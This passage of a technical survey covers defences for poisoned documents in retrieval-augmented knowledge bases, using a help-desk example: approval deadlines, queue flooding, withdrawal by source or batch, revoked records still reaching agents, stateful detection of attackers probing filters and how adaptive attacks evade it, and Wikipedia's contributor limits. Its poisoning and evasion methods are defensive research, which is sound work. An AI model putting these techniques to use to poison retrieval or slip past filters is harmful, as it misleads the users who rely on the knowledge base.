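- **Provisional:** searchable but not yet approved.
- **Trusted:** approved and searchable.
- **Hidden:** out of the results because the deadline passed without approval.
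- **Revoked:** approved at first, then withdrawn from the results.

A hidden document that passes its check late becomes trusted and can't become provisional again, so an attacker gets only one period of unchecked visibility per document. Submitting a reworded copy as a new document would presumably give the attacker another period, but a limit on submissions could make this slower or more expensive.

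The design limits unvetted exposure, the time for which users can retrieve an unchecked document:

*E_u ≤ T_p + δ_hide*

Here *T_p* is the time allowed before the deadline, and *δ_hide* is the enforcement delay, the time the system takes to stop returning an expired document. With a ten-minute deadline and a two-second enforcement delay, an unchecked document is visible for at most ten minutes and two seconds.

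The limit on how long unchecked documents stay visible holds under load only if the timer that hides them runs separately from the checking queue. If hiding a document is another job in that queue, a slow checker delays it too. Xu and colleagues found that, with a fifty-fold backlog, unchecked documents stayed visible for about fifty times the deadline when hiding and checking shared a queue, and for about one deadline when they were separate.

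The enforcement delay depends on how the system hides documents. In Milvus, a vector database, changing a document's status inside the index took longer than about 0.4 seconds one time in twenty under the two looser consistency settings. A delay that long adds over 40% to a one-second deadline but makes no practical difference to a one-hour deadline.

### Four policies under a backlog

Xu and colleagues compared four policies on 600 posts from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions. Their poisoned passages repeated a target question and added assertive filler. The researchers simulated a checker that made no mistakes, slowed it until it fell behind, and counted how often searches for the target questions returned a poisoned passage. They ran the comparison on five sets of data.

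| Policy | Median poisoned retrievals | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Show at once, never check | 49 | 42–49 |
| Show at once, check with no deadline | 34 | 29–34 |
| Show at once, hide after one second unless approved | 7 | 6–7 |
| Check before showing | 0 | 0 |

The deadline cut poisoned retrievals by about four-fifths compared with checking documents whenever the queue reached them. A two-second deadline doubled the count to 14, and a 0.3-second deadline reduced it to 3. Each poisoned retrieval was as harmful as before, because a poisoned passage displaced the same share of clean results under all three policies that made it visible. The count of 49 depends on how long the test ran, because nothing removed the poison in that case.

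The deadline helped only when the checker had a backlog. When the checker kept up, the median was 3 with or without the deadline. The experiment ended at retrieval, so it did not measure how many answers the poisoned passages would have changed.

Checking documents before making them available delayed clean ones by 6.3 seconds under the backlog and 0.62 seconds without one. With the deadline, clean documents appeared within three milliseconds, but under the backlog all six in each run disappeared before the checker reached them. Five came back after a median gap of 5.3 seconds, and the sixth was still missing when the test ended.

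With human reviewers, these gaps could last for hours. If review takes five hours and the deadline is one hour, a help-desk page posted at 9:00 disappears at 10:00 and returns at 14:00, so a customer who asks at 11:00 doesn't get the new instructions. Xu and colleagues recommend reviewing documents before publishing them wherever such gaps are unacceptable, and some wikis also review edits before publication. The design allows different deadlines for different documents, so the help desk could show outage notices at once and hold back changes to account-recovery pages, where a false telephone number could do serious harm within an hour.

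Hiding documents can also leave a search with too few results. If the system removes hidden documents only after searching, it may fetch ten candidates to fill five places and find that six are hidden. In tests with 30% of the store hidden and twice as many candidates as places, 0.7% of searches returned too few results when the hidden documents were spread evenly, and 26% did when they were concentrated around the test questions. Fetching four times as many candidates as places solved the problem in these tests.

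As with scoping by group, an attacker might exploit this by filling all ten candidate places with expired documents. Having the index itself exclude hidden documents avoids the problem, but searches may take longer to reflect the change.

### Poisoned documents that pass the check

Xu and colleagues then replaced the perfect checker with a real detector. It measures how similar the two halves of a passage are, because passages that repeat a question tend to have similar halves. It also measures how far the passage is from its ten nearest neighbours in the store. They set the detector's threshold on one group of posts and tested it on another.

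The detector caught 125 of 128 poisoned passages made by the method used to set the threshold, but only 4 of 64 disguised with a suffix of natural text. It also refused 65 of 320 clean passages, a false-positive rate of about 20%. At that rate, the help desk would refuse about 400 of its 2,000 legitimate documents a day.

The researchers next replayed the detector's decisions on 300 new documents. The detector had approved 38 poisoned documents, and all 38 were still searchable at the end of the test under every policy that used it. It had also refused 29 clean documents. These were never searchable under the policy that checked documents first, while the other two policies made them searchable briefly and then removed them.

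A deadline can't help once the check has approved a poisoned document, because the deadline applies only to documents still waiting for a decision. The approved document is then trusted and stays searchable until someone discovers the mistake.

For a rough calculation, suppose the check misses 5% of poisoned documents, the deadline is one hour, and the company needs 30 days (720 hours) to discover a document that it wrongly approved. The average exposure is then at most

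*0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 720 ≈ 37 hours*

Cutting the deadline to one minute saves less than an hour, while halving either the miss rate or the time to discovery saves 18 hours.

Insiders benefit most from this weakness. Provenance checks can't stop someone with a valid key, so Xu and colleagues also require every document to pass a content check. But an insider's ordinary-looking page with one false number may pass both checks. The design also assumes that the administrators who control document states are honest.

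### Flooding the checking queue

An attacker can create a backlog by submitting many harmless documents. If *a* documents arrive per second for *t* seconds and the checker handles *c* per second, the backlog afterwards is *(a − c)t*. For example, if 50 documents arrive per second for one minute and the checker handles 10 per second, the backlog is 2,400 documents and the last one waits four minutes. If honest users keep submitting five documents per second after the flood, clearing the backlog takes eight minutes.

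The harm from the flood depends on the company's policy. If the company checks documents before showing them, honest documents wait up to four minutes. If it shows them before checking and sets no deadline for the check, a poisoned document submitted at the end of the flood stays visible for four minutes. Withdrawing unchecked documents after one minute cuts that to one minute, but an honest document submitted at the same moment then disappears for three minutes. The attacker may want this if the honest document is a correction.

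A rate limit protects the queue by reducing arrivals. If each account may submit five documents a day, the flood of 3,000 takes 600 accounts. At the British price of $0.10 for a verification code, verifying them would cost about $60, so a limit per account may not be enough on an open channel. If the company instead limits the whole ticket channel to five documents a second, the checker keeps up no matter how many accounts the attacker has. A separate queue for staff edits would keep them from waiting behind the tickets.

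Xu and colleagues did not test rate limits. They created their backlog by slowing the checker and assumed an attacker supplied at most 5% of incoming documents.

Measurements from network security show that a short flood can delay a checker for many minutes. Gelenbe and Nasereddin (2025), in *Attack Mitigation in Gateways of Pervasive Systems*, flooded a server whose attack detector needs about three milliseconds for each packet, a small unit of network data. A ten-second flood left some 154,000 packets in the queue, which the server took around 15 minutes to clear. Multiplying the number of packets by three milliseconds gives under eight minutes, so this simple estimate of the waiting time can be too optimistic.

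When the researchers added a device that released packets to the server at least three milliseconds apart, the server's queue stayed below about 30 packets, but the backlog built up at the device. Holding excess documents outside the checker would likewise keep the checker running without shortening anyone's wait. To reduce the total backlog, the system has to refuse some submissions. Gelenbe and Nasereddin dropped blocks of packets during an attack, including legitimate ones. A help desk that dropped submissions this way would need to tell honest senders to resubmit.

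### Withdrawing a source, a batch or a single document

When someone finds a poisoned document that the check approved, the company has to decide how much else to withdraw. Xu and colleagues tested a design that records the lineage of every stored chunk, including its document, version, source and ingestion batch. The company can then withdraw a source, a batch or a single item without rebuilding the store.

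In their test, all three scopes removed every poisoned document, but withdrawing by source also removed about 83% of the clean documents, compared with 43% by batch and none by item. These percentages depend on how the researchers mixed clean and poisoned documents, so they could be quite different in another store.

The evidence should determine how much to withdraw. Withdrawing a whole source makes sense when an attacker controls the publisher or its credentials, because any of its documents may be false. Withdrawing a batch is better when the evidence points to one upload or import. Withdrawing a single document requires evidence that identifies it and a reliable record of everything derived from it. If the withdrawal is narrower than the evidence supports, related poisoned documents may stay in the store.

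A thief might use a help-desk employee's password on Tuesday to edit twenty pages. If the company can tell from its logs when the theft happened, it can restore Monday's versions of those pages and keep the employee's 300 older ones. If the attacker is an insider, the company may not know when the misuse began, and may have to hide all 300 pages until someone has reviewed them. The review would start with the pages that customers need most.

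*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes RAGForensics, a system that traces reported wrong answers to the poisoned texts that caused them. For each question, it retrieves the most relevant texts, identifies those responsible for the error, and repeats the search until no poisoned text remains among the top results. This can help operators withdraw individual documents, but poisoned documents about unreported questions may remain.

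If an insider adds one false sentence to a useful page, withdrawing the whole page also removes correct instructions. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) argues that most tracing methods leave operators to choose between removing too much and too little, and proposes tracing poison to individual characters in the text.

*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) reports the same problem in the stored memories of AI agents (programs that use a language model to carry out tasks). Munirathinam planted 30 poisoned entries and compared seven ways to clean the store. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 on a scale where doing nothing and deleting the whole store both score zero. Tools that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036. But no automatic method short of deleting the whole store could remove false instructions embedded in legitimate entries from trusted sources. These are the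 closest match to an insider's edit, and Munirathinam's recovery tool quarantines the affected entries for a person to review. He built both the tool and the benchmark, so the scores need independent confirmation.

### Making a withdrawal complete

Some systems build summaries or tables of facts from their documents, and these can still contain false information after the company has withdrawn the original document. Choudhary (2026), in *Keep Your Receipts*, studied a knowledge graph, a network of facts and summaries that a language model had built from 300 medical abstracts, 61 of them from papers that journals had retracted. Before any cleaning, 32.2% of searches returned at least one item that the unretracted papers did not support. Deleting only the facts extracted directly from the retracted papers reduced this to 28.0%.

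Choudhary also had the model record which source statements supported each item as it created the item. He used these records to decide what to delete, but removed every summary that drew on a retracted paper because the model's records for summaries were often wrong. This cut the share to 0.4%.

Withholding a document's text can fail for the same reason. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a test that excluded the text of an unregistered amendment to the UK building guidance. The amendment's wording still reached the language model through descriptions in the knowledge graph for 14 of 16 test items. A help desk that automatically summarises its wiki would need to hide or rebuild those summaries whenever it withdraws a page.

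The search software also has to exclude documents marked as withdrawn. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, stored a revoked policy and its replacement in five memory systems for AI agents. Two configurations returned the revoked policy ahead of the current one, one by default and the other after the researchers switched off its filter. Agents using these two configurations took an unsafe action in 43.1% of trials. Telling the model to ignore outdated facts reduced this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked records before they reached the model reduced the rate to zero in 1,620 trials.

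Hiding a document does not erase it. *Ghost Vectors* (2026) reports that researchers recovered patients' surnames from database files after the system had marked the records as deleted. Keeping a hidden copy of a poisoned document can be useful, and *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) recommends quarantining suspect material and recording its lineage before deletion so that investigators don't lose the evidence. The company also has to keep its list of withdrawn documents for as long as it keeps old backups. If it restores a backup without applying that list, the false telephone number becomes searchable again, still marked as approved.

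## Experiments on detecting attackers who probe a filter

A poisoned document can be withdrawn only after someone has found it. An attacker who probes the filter by trial and error may be detectable earlier, because the rejected versions usually resemble each other. Stateful detection compares each submission with earlier ones to find such similarities. Researchers developed it to protect image classifiers, but attackers there soon learned to disguise their trials.

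### The decision rule

The software stores a compact representation of each submission, such as an embedding, and measures how close each new submission is to the stored ones. If a new submission is unusually close to several of them, the software can block it, slow the account down or alert an investigator.

One common rule takes the *k* earlier submissions that lie closest to the new submission *x* and flags *x* if their average distance from it is below a threshold *τ*:

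*(1/k) Σ distance(x, xᵢ) < τ*

Suppose the help desk sets *k* at 2 and *τ* at 0.10, and an attacker sends five near-identical tickets with the same wrong phone number. The closest ordinary tickets are at least 0.40 away.

| Version | Distances to the two closest earlier submissions | Average | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 and 0.44 | 0.42 | No |
| 2 | 0.04 and 0.40 | 0.22 | No |
| 3 | 0.03 and 0.05 | 0.04 | Yes |
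| 4 | 0.02 and 0.04 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.03 and 0.03 | 0.03 | Yes |

With *k* = 1, the rule would catch the second version, but it would also catch an employee who fixes a typo and resubmits the page. The result also depends on whose submissions the software compares. If the five tickets came from five accounts, the rule would flag none of them with a separate history for each account, but the same three as before with a single shared history.

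### Counting the accounts an attacker needs

The early experiments dealt with adversarial examples, which are images with changes that a person barely notices but that make a classifier give the wrong label. An attacker who can only submit images and read the labels finds such an image by submitting thousands of slightly different versions.

In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) kept a separate history for each account and set *k* at 50. They chose the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would raise an alarm. To compare images, they trained a neural network to give similar representations to an image and its rotated or brightened copies. Each alarm cancels the account, so the attacker loses one account for every alarm raised before the attack succeeds and has to open another to continue.

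| Attack | Success rate | Images submitted | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack, unmodified | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| NES, unmodified | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| NES, disguised by a trained network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |

The two unmodified attacks used about 51 images per account, one more than the 50 earlier images the rule needs for its comparison. For the third attack, the researchers trained a network to make successive images look different to the detector without changing their labels. This raised the number of images per account to about 138.

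The defence made the attacks more expensive but didn't stop them. If a phone check were the only barrier to opening an account, 97 accounts would cost about $25 at the average US price of $0.26 per code. A help desk also could not copy the setting of *k* = 50, because the detector can't raise its first alarm until the 51st trial. After 50 independent trials against a content filter with a 5% miss rate, an attacker has a 92% chance of getting at least one document accepted.

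Attackers can also wait for the history to expire. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the system keeps each image for 100 hours, an attacker who wants to avoid all 97 alarms on one account needs more than a year. A history that holds a fixed number of entries is easier to clear, because the attacker can fill it with harmless submissions. At five submissions a day, one account would take over five years to refill a private history of 10,000 entries. If the history were shared, the help desk's 2,000 legitimate documents a day would push an entry out in five days.

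If an account is banned immediately, the attacker learns which submission was too similar to the others. Chen and colleagues suggest delaying the ban, for example until the account's total number of submissions reaches the next power of two. The delay hides when the account was flagged, but it also lets the attacker make more submissions from each account, so they might need only half as many accounts.

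### One history for all accounts

In *Blacklight*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2020) assumed that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Their system keeps one shared history for all users. It rejects images that match earlier ones but bans nobody, so an honest user who triggers a false alarm has one image rejected but keeps the account.

Blacklight rounds each image's pixel values and slides a short window along them. It hashes the contents of each window and keeps 50 of the hashes as the image's fingerprint. If more than 25 of these match the fingerprint of any earlier image, Blacklight rejects the new one. The hashes include a secret value, so an attacker can't work out the fingerprint in advance.

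In tests on four image collections, this rule wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. It detected all five types of attack in every run, typically after two to seven images for four of them and after 19 to 48 images for the slow boundary attack. When Blacklight rejected the images it detected, no attack succeeded within 100,000 submissions. Attackers who kept opening new accounts succeeded against the earlier per-account detector in 78% to 100% of cases, partly because that detector cleared its history after each alarm.

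Blacklight also clears its history about once a day to save storage. An attacker who stopped at each rejection and resumed after the next reset needed 1,092 days on average with the fastest attack. The delay is that long only because the attack needs more than a thousand images, and someone who needs ten trials could finish in ten days.

### Learning from the rejections

Blacklight had a perfect record until Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used the detector's responses to evade it. Each rejection or ban reveals something about how similar two submissions can be without being flagged. Their method uses the first submissions to estimate this limit, then makes later ones different enough to avoid detection.

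They added the method to six existing attacks and tested them against Blacklight, the design by Chen and colleagues, a detector for malware files, and PIHA, which uses a hash meant to stay stable when an image changes slightly. The best of the improved attacks raised the success rate from close to 0% to almost 100% against each of the four defences on multiple datasets. Several modified versions of the defences did little better.

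The attacks required no knowledge of which defence was running, or whether there was one. A help desk that replies "rejected: too similar to an earlier ticket" would give attackers the information this method uses. If it gave the same unexplained reply to every rejected ticket, attackers would find it harder to tell a similarity rejection from a content rejection, but honest authors would not learn why their tickets were rejected.

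### Detection against false alarms

A company could respond by also flagging submissions that are less alike, but this catches more honest ones. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derived limits on what this can achieve.

Their simplest model is easiest to follow with one measurement per submission. The detector rounds the measurement to the nearest whole number and raises an alarm if two submissions round to the same number. Honest submissions each lie near a different whole number. The attacker takes an ordinary submission and adds a random change with standard deviation *β*. If *q* is the probability that this change is larger than 0.5, then

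*detection rate ≤ 1 − q(1 − FPR)*

where *FPR* is the false-positive rate. The best case for the defender is an original that sits exactly on a whole number, since any other position makes it easier to cross into the next one.

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the limit is 95% for *β* = 0.25, 69% for *β* = 0.5 and 39% for *β* = 1. Raising the false-positive rate to 10% increases the limit for *β* = 1 only to 44%.

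For submissions with *d* measurements, the published formula replaces *q* with *q* to the power *d*, the probability that every measurement changes by more than 0.5. Because a change that large in just one measurement is enough to escape, the published limit is correct but much looser than it could be. With ten measurements, *β* = 0.25 and a false-positive rate of 1%, it allows a detection rate of almost 100%, while a calculation based on at least one measurement changing gives 63%.

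Hooda and colleagues also derived a more general limit, which falls as honest submissions become more alike. This is a problem for a help desk, where hundreds of tickets may describe the same fault. However, an attacker learns less from more varied trials. In their experiments with Blacklight and PIHA, larger changes were harder to detect but were a less reliable guide to which direction to move in. Similarly, an attacker who rewrites a whole ticket and gets it accepted doesn't know which of the changes mattered.

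### Judging a whole series

An attacker can keep each pair of submissions dissimilar enough to escape detection, but a long search still produces many moderately similar ones. In *Query Provenance Analysis*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a detector that evaluates the whole series of submissions. It links each new image to the most similar earlier one if their similarity exceeds a minimum, then adds up the similarities within each linked group.

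For example, suppose a pairwise detector flags similarities above 0.8, and an attacker submits fifty documents, each after the first having a similarity of 0.6 to an earlier one. The detector flags none of them, but the group's 49 links give it a total score of 29.4, while two ordinary documents that happen to be equally similar score 0.6. A statistical test picks out groups with unusually high scores. A trained classifier then examines the shape of each group, since attacks tend to branch out from one version, move to a better one and branch out again.

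Attacks improved with the method of Feng and colleagues succeeded on average 4.08% of the time against this detector, 77.63% against Blacklight and 87.72% against PIHA. The detector wrongly flagged 0.23% of frames from the same videos, which resemble each other even without an attack, compared with 31.68% for Blacklight and 23.66% for PIHA.

However, the new detector reacts later. It examines only groups of more than 15 images and took about 20 images to detect an ordinary attack, while the other two detectors took about five. Its worst results, success rates of 18% and 20%, came from attacks that sometimes finished within ten images. A knowledge-base attacker may also need few trials. For example, the ten-step halving search would end before this detector examined the group.

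Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, distinguish attacks from harmless repetition by how a classifier's confidence scores change over time. Their system groups similar images and, for groups of at least 15, tests whether each score depends on earlier ones. An attacker chooses each image based on the last result, so the scores follow a trend. Stills from a security camera also look alike, but their scores show no such trend.

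The researchers tested their system and Blacklight on two image collections, using 100 series of attack images and 300 harmless series for each. Of the harmless series, 200 consisted of very similar images. The researchers' system flagged every attack and no harmless series. Blacklight also flagged every attack, but it wrongly flagged 197 of the 200 harmless series of similar images in one collection and 172 in the other. Adjusting Blacklight to avoid these false alarms reduced the attacks it caught to 53 and 41 out of 100.

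The results against attackers who adapt are weaker evidence. No attack using the method of Feng and colleagues beat the first stage within 50,000 images, but in the same test Blacklight also stopped every attack on the smaller images. Li, Zhang and colleagues had recorded success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two types of attack on that collection. The attacks in the 2026 test needed at least 20,000 images even without a defence, while the 2024 versions averaged between 605 and 13,237 on the same two collections. Lee and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks only against the first stage. An attacker who prepared a batch of variants in advance and submitted them in random order might leave no trend for the second stage to detect.

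Both newer designs handle false alarms on similar harmless images better than Blacklight does, and the 2024 design held up well against the attack that had defeated its predecessors. But each team tested its own design, and Blacklight had also stopped every attack in its developers' tests three years before Feng and colleagues defeated it.

### From images to documents

None of these six studies tested documents entering a knowledge base, so the argument for using stateful detection there is by analogy. Chen and colleagues wrote that other kinds of input would each need a suitable similarity measure. Li, Shan and colleagues left testing on language for future work, although programmers had already used similar fingerprints on text to find copied source code and spam.

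The analogy is closest when an attacker makes small edits. Kumar and Sahaym's attacker replaced one word at a time, so successive versions were almost identical. Even a simple comparison would probably have linked them within a few submissions.

The analogy with image attacks fails because text can be paraphrased. An adversarial image has to stay close to the original picture, so the trials stay close to each other, but a false telephone number can appear in a complaint, a set of instructions or a thank-you note. Fingerprints based on runs of words are poor at detecting paraphrases. A twenty-word sentence contains sixteen runs of five words. Changing one word in the middle leaves eleven of them intact, enough for a match under Blacklight's rule of more than half, but changing every fifth word leaves none. Embeddings still place the original and reworded sentences close together, but they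 do the same with honest pages on one subject.

Some features are harder for the attacker to vary, because a poisoned document has to stay close to the target question to reach the top results and has to contain the false claim. The help desk could therefore look for one unfamiliar telephone number in many differently worded tickets. This check would catch only less careful attackers, since one who expected it could use a different false number in each trial and insert the number they want people to call only at the end.

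A more basic problem is that honest authors would set off false alarms. Two random photographs rarely match, but a new version of a wiki page nearly always matches the old one. If 5% of the help desk's 2,000 legitimate documents a day are corrected versions of earlier ones, a simple similarity rule would raise 100 false alarms a day, which would take one person more than eight hours to check at five minutes each. The company could ignore similarity between versions of the same page, but then an insider could test one version after another on a page of their own.

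Comparing new documents only with rejected ones might work better. An employee's corrected draft resembles one rejected document, but an attacker facing a filter with a 5% miss rate will soon submit documents that resemble many. The company might raise an alarm when a new document resembles three rejected ones. Like counting rejections per account, this method could raise false alarms when the filter wrongly rejects documents in a bulk upload, because one product launch could produce several similar rejections at once.

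The test of scores over time could help here, because the launch team wrote its pages before seeing any verdict and their scores should show no trend. It would help less with honest corrections, since an author who repeatedly fixes and resubmits a rejected page is also responding to the filter, and the scores should improve with each attempt as an attacker's do. The text is better evidence, and a reviewer could usually tell the two apart by reading three versions side by side. An honest author removes or corrects the suspicious claim, while an attacker keeps it and changes the words around it.

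### Responding to an alert

A company can respond without banning an account by changing how the filter treats only the suspicious group's submissions.

Suppose a stricter threshold would reduce the share of variants that pass from 5% to 1%, but raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 10%. An attacker submitting variants blindly would then need 1,000 submissions on average to find ten that pass, up from 200. Applying the stricter threshold to all 2,000 legitimate documents a day would wrongly reject 200 of them. Applying it only to later submissions that resemble the suspicious group would wrongly reject two a day if twenty of those daily submissions were legitimate.

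Human review is more useful for an alert than for a single odd document, because the reviewer can read the whole group together. The reviewer also has to check documents in the group that the filter has already accepted. In the five-ticket example, the first two tickets arrive before the rule can react, and at a miss rate of 5% there is about a 10% chance that at least one of them is already searchable. The company could hide the group's accepted documents until the review is finished.

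A shared history also shows which accounts submit similar material, so the company can apply one limit to all of them. With twenty accounts, the search that would take two days under separate limits then takes forty, as it would with one account. This restores much of the protection that a per-account limit loses when accounts are cheap, provided that the alert comes early and the attacker's paraphrases don't hide the connection.

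Similar text is only weak evidence that accounts have the same owner. During an outage, hundreds of customers may paste the same error message into their tickets, and a shared limit would stop most of them from getting help. An attacker could also copy an honest customer's ticket to use up that customer's allowance. The company could keep replying to these customers and apply the limit only to what enters the knowledge base.

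Li, Shan and colleagues considered misleading the attacker with false results but chose plain rejection, because false results take more computation and might accidentally give an attacker correct information. A help desk could mislead an attacker by thanking the sender but quarantining the ticket so that it doesn't appear in search results. If the attacker then asked the assistant about a phrase from the ticket, the help desk might notice by comparing new questions in the chat log with quarantined tickets, though an honest customer may also ask about their own ticket.

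### Rehearsal on a private copy

Stateful detection works only on submissions that reach the company. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test thousands of variants on their own computer and submit only those that pass. The company then receives a few finished documents and has no rejected versions to compare them with. Chen and colleagues state that their approach can't detect attacks prepared entirely offline.

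The attacker doesn't always need an exact copy. Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers of different sizes on the same pictures and prepared altered images using only one of them. The other, which had no special protection, mislabelled 59% or 74% of these images, depending on the method. When the attacker wanted one particular wrong label, the rate was 19%. Special training reduced the three figures to 16%, 14% and 1%, but raised the error rate on unaltered images from 7.8% to 14.6%. The setup favoured the attacker somewhat, since an outsider would rarely have the same training data.

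It may be easy to obtain a copy of a document filter, because some defences have public code and many companies use publicly available embedding models. Keeping the threshold and calibration data secret makes the copy less accurate, so the real filter rejects more of the attacker's submissions and the attacker is easier to detect. If half the documents tested on the copy pass the real filter, getting ten accepted takes about twenty submissions and leaves about ten rejections in the history. If 95% pass, it takes ten or eleven submissions, and there may be no rejections.

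An attacker can also build a copy of the filter by submitting examples and recording how the filter classifies them, but this leaves traces. In the version Chen and colleagues tried, building the copy took 8,192 images and 82 accounts, and the resulting attack succeeded only 14% of the time.

Insiders are the most likely to have an exact copy of the filter. An engineer who maintains it needs a test system and may run a hundred documents through it as part of the job. If the company records who tests which documents there, it can later compare a suspicious wiki page with the engineer's trials. But an engineer who can copy the code and settings can run the same trials at home. An insider who changes one digit on an existing page may not need to test the edit beforehand, since many filters would accept it.

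## Observations from open-editing sites that restrict contributors

Researchers have mostly tested write permissions, rate limits, delays and probing detectors one or two at a time, on stores of test documents. Wikipedia has combined similar controls for many years against real vandals and spammers. Studies of Wikipedia and other wikis also measure how many honest contributions are lost because of a restriction, which the experiments rarely measured.

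### How Wikipedia combines its controls

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia pages without an account, and on most language editions the change appears at once. The site keeps every past version of an article, so editors can undo (or "revert") a bad change by restoring an earlier version. Wikipedia also uses several other controls.

| Control | When it acts | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Account thresholds | Before an edit | The account's age and number of edits |
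| Page protection | Before an edit | The editor's privileges |
| Edit-rate limits | Before an edit | The number of recent edits |
| Edit filters | When the user saves | The text and details of the account |
| Bots and patrol | After publication | The text and the edit history |
| Address checks | After a suspicion arises | Network addresses that accounts share |

Volunteers write the rules for the edit filters. A rule can check for a phrase and for the age of the account that submitted it, so Pathak and Sharma's limit on document-only filters doesn't apply. Page protection resembles the help desk's rule that only the security team may edit account-recovery pages.

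On the English edition, an account becomes "autoconfirmed" after four days and ten edits, which can be small corrections or changes to the user's own profile page. Extra accounts can help an attacker get around a daily quota but can't shorten this wait, though many accounts can go through it in parallel. An attacker who registers 100 accounts on Monday can have them all autoconfirmed by Friday after making 1,000 trivial edits. The threshold delays the first attack by four days but barely delays later ones, because the attacker can keep some of these accounts in reserve.

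### Reserving new articles for established accounts

In 2011, volunteers on English Wikipedia voted to let only autoconfirmed accounts publish new articles. Wikipedia's *Autoconfirmed article creation trial* records that the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, blocked the rule at first and agreed to test it in 2017. An administrator with the username Kudpung (2018), who supported the rule, estimated that up to 80% of a day's new articles were inappropriate.

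The trial, known as ACTRIAL, ran from 14 September 2017 to 14 March 2018. Newer accounts could still write a draft and submit it to volunteer reviewers. *Autoconfirmed article creation trial/Post-trial Research Report*, by Warncke-Wang, Kaldari and Horn, compared the trial's first two months with earlier years and with forecasts from past trends. The table combines the report's figures with one from the project's detailed results page, *Research:Autoconfirmed article creation trial*.

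| Measure | Earlier years | During the trial |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts per month | 153,600 | 151,000 |
| New accounts that edited in both their first and fifth weeks | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Drafts submitted for review per day | 53.9 | 137 |

The fall in registrations was within the forecast range, and the researchers could not tell whether the trial caused the rise in retention. Volunteers had to delete significantly fewer new articles, and the encyclopedia's growth did not slow significantly. Articles that passed an automatic check for spam, vandalism and attacks on people were about as good as before.

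Much of the work moved to the people who review drafts. Reading the extra 83 drafts a day would take nearly seven hours at five minutes each, and the reviewers' backlog grew faster than in any comparable period. Patrollers, who check articles after publication, had a backlog of more than 14,000 articles when the trial began. It shrank considerably, but mainly because of an organised effort from mid-December through January.

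Only about 1.2% of the pages that began as drafts became articles. Many authors may never have submitted their drafts, so this isn't the reviewers' rejection rate, but honest work probably got stuck in draft too. Kudpung quotes an administrator who had looked at a small sample of drafts and found reviewers rejecting potentially good articles over style. She added that anyone can repair a weak article once it is public, whereas a draft's author has to fix it alone. A help desk that sends new contributors' pages to a private queue would also lose repairs from other people.

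*ACTRIAL wrap-up* (Kudpung, 2018) reported that reviewers noticed a large increase in unsuitable pages after the trial ended and the old rules returned. This evidence rests on reviewers' impressions, but if the increase was real, it strengthens the case that the rule had caused the earlier fall. Editors then voted 207 to 26 to make the rule permanent.

Another administrator in that debate said the rule made paid advertising detectable from simple signs in an account's behaviour. Advertisers now had to make ten edits before publishing, which may have left a recognisable pattern. If so, a write restriction can help detect attackers even when it doesn't keep them out.

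The trial restricted only the creation of articles, so newer accounts could still edit any existing article that an administrator had not protected. A help desk that copied the rule would stop a new contractor from adding a false account-recovery page but not from changing one digit on the real page. Such edits were much harder to detect in Patil's experiment.

### Requiring an account

Requiring an account changes who contributes, even when accounts are free. In *The Hidden Costs of Requiring Accounts*, Hill and Shaw (2020) studied 136 wikis that had let people edit without an account and then suddenly required one. All were on Wikia (now Fandom), which hosts sites about games, television and other interests.

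The researchers compared the eight weeks before each change with the eight weeks after it. They fitted a separate time trend for each wiki, so that a wiki already in decline wouldn't make the rule look harmful, and estimated the jump at the change. They counted an edit as bad if a later edit restored the page exactly to its previous state. As another measure of good work, they counted each word in an edit once for every later version in which it survived, up to seven. The table shows weekly estimates for a typical wiki.

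| Weekly measure | Account optional | Account required | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts editing for the first time | 6.64 | 8.12 | +22% |
| Edits that someone reverted | 44 | 10 | −77% |
| Edits that nobody reverted | 617 | 409 | −34% |
| Surviving words, counted once per version | 126,000 | 70,200 | −44% |

The typical wiki avoided 34 bad edits a week but lost 208 good ones, about six for each bad edit avoided. An administrator who watched only the share of bad edits would have missed this loss, because that share fell from 6.7% to 2.4%.

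People who already had accounts also contributed less. The model's coefficient *τ* for their lasting edits was −0.455, which means that the rule multiplied the number of those edits by *e^τ*, or about 0.63, a fall of 37%. Hill and Shaw think unregistered contributors prompt regular ones to act, for instance by adding a rough paragraph that a regular then improves. Part of the loss may also be repairs that were no longer needed, since undoing vandalism seems to count as a lasting edit. That could explain at most about 34 of the 208 lost edits, one for each bad edit avoided.

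These averages hide large differences between wikis, as lasting edits fell on 86 of them and rose on 50. Administrators also chose when to change the rule, and there was no control group of comparable wikis without the change. If many administrators acted during a wave of vandalism that would soon have passed, the 77% overstates the rule's effect on bad edits.

Even an optional request to register can discourage people from editing. *Research:Value of IP Editing*, a Wikimedia research page, describes an experiment in which people were asked to register before editing but could decline. Registrations tripled, but overall productivity fell by 25% because fewer people finished their edits. When the option to continue without an account was more obvious, productivity still fell by 15%.

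Requiring an account would lose the help desk very few contributions to the staff wiki, where every employee already has a login. Most of the lost contributions would come from customers and forum members. Whether avoiding one bad contribution justifies losing six others depends on the subject. A fan site can tolerate some vandalism, but one false recovery number could harm a customer more than several missing tips would have helped. But the lost contributions may include a customer's message that the number is wrong.

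### Reviewing edits before readers see them

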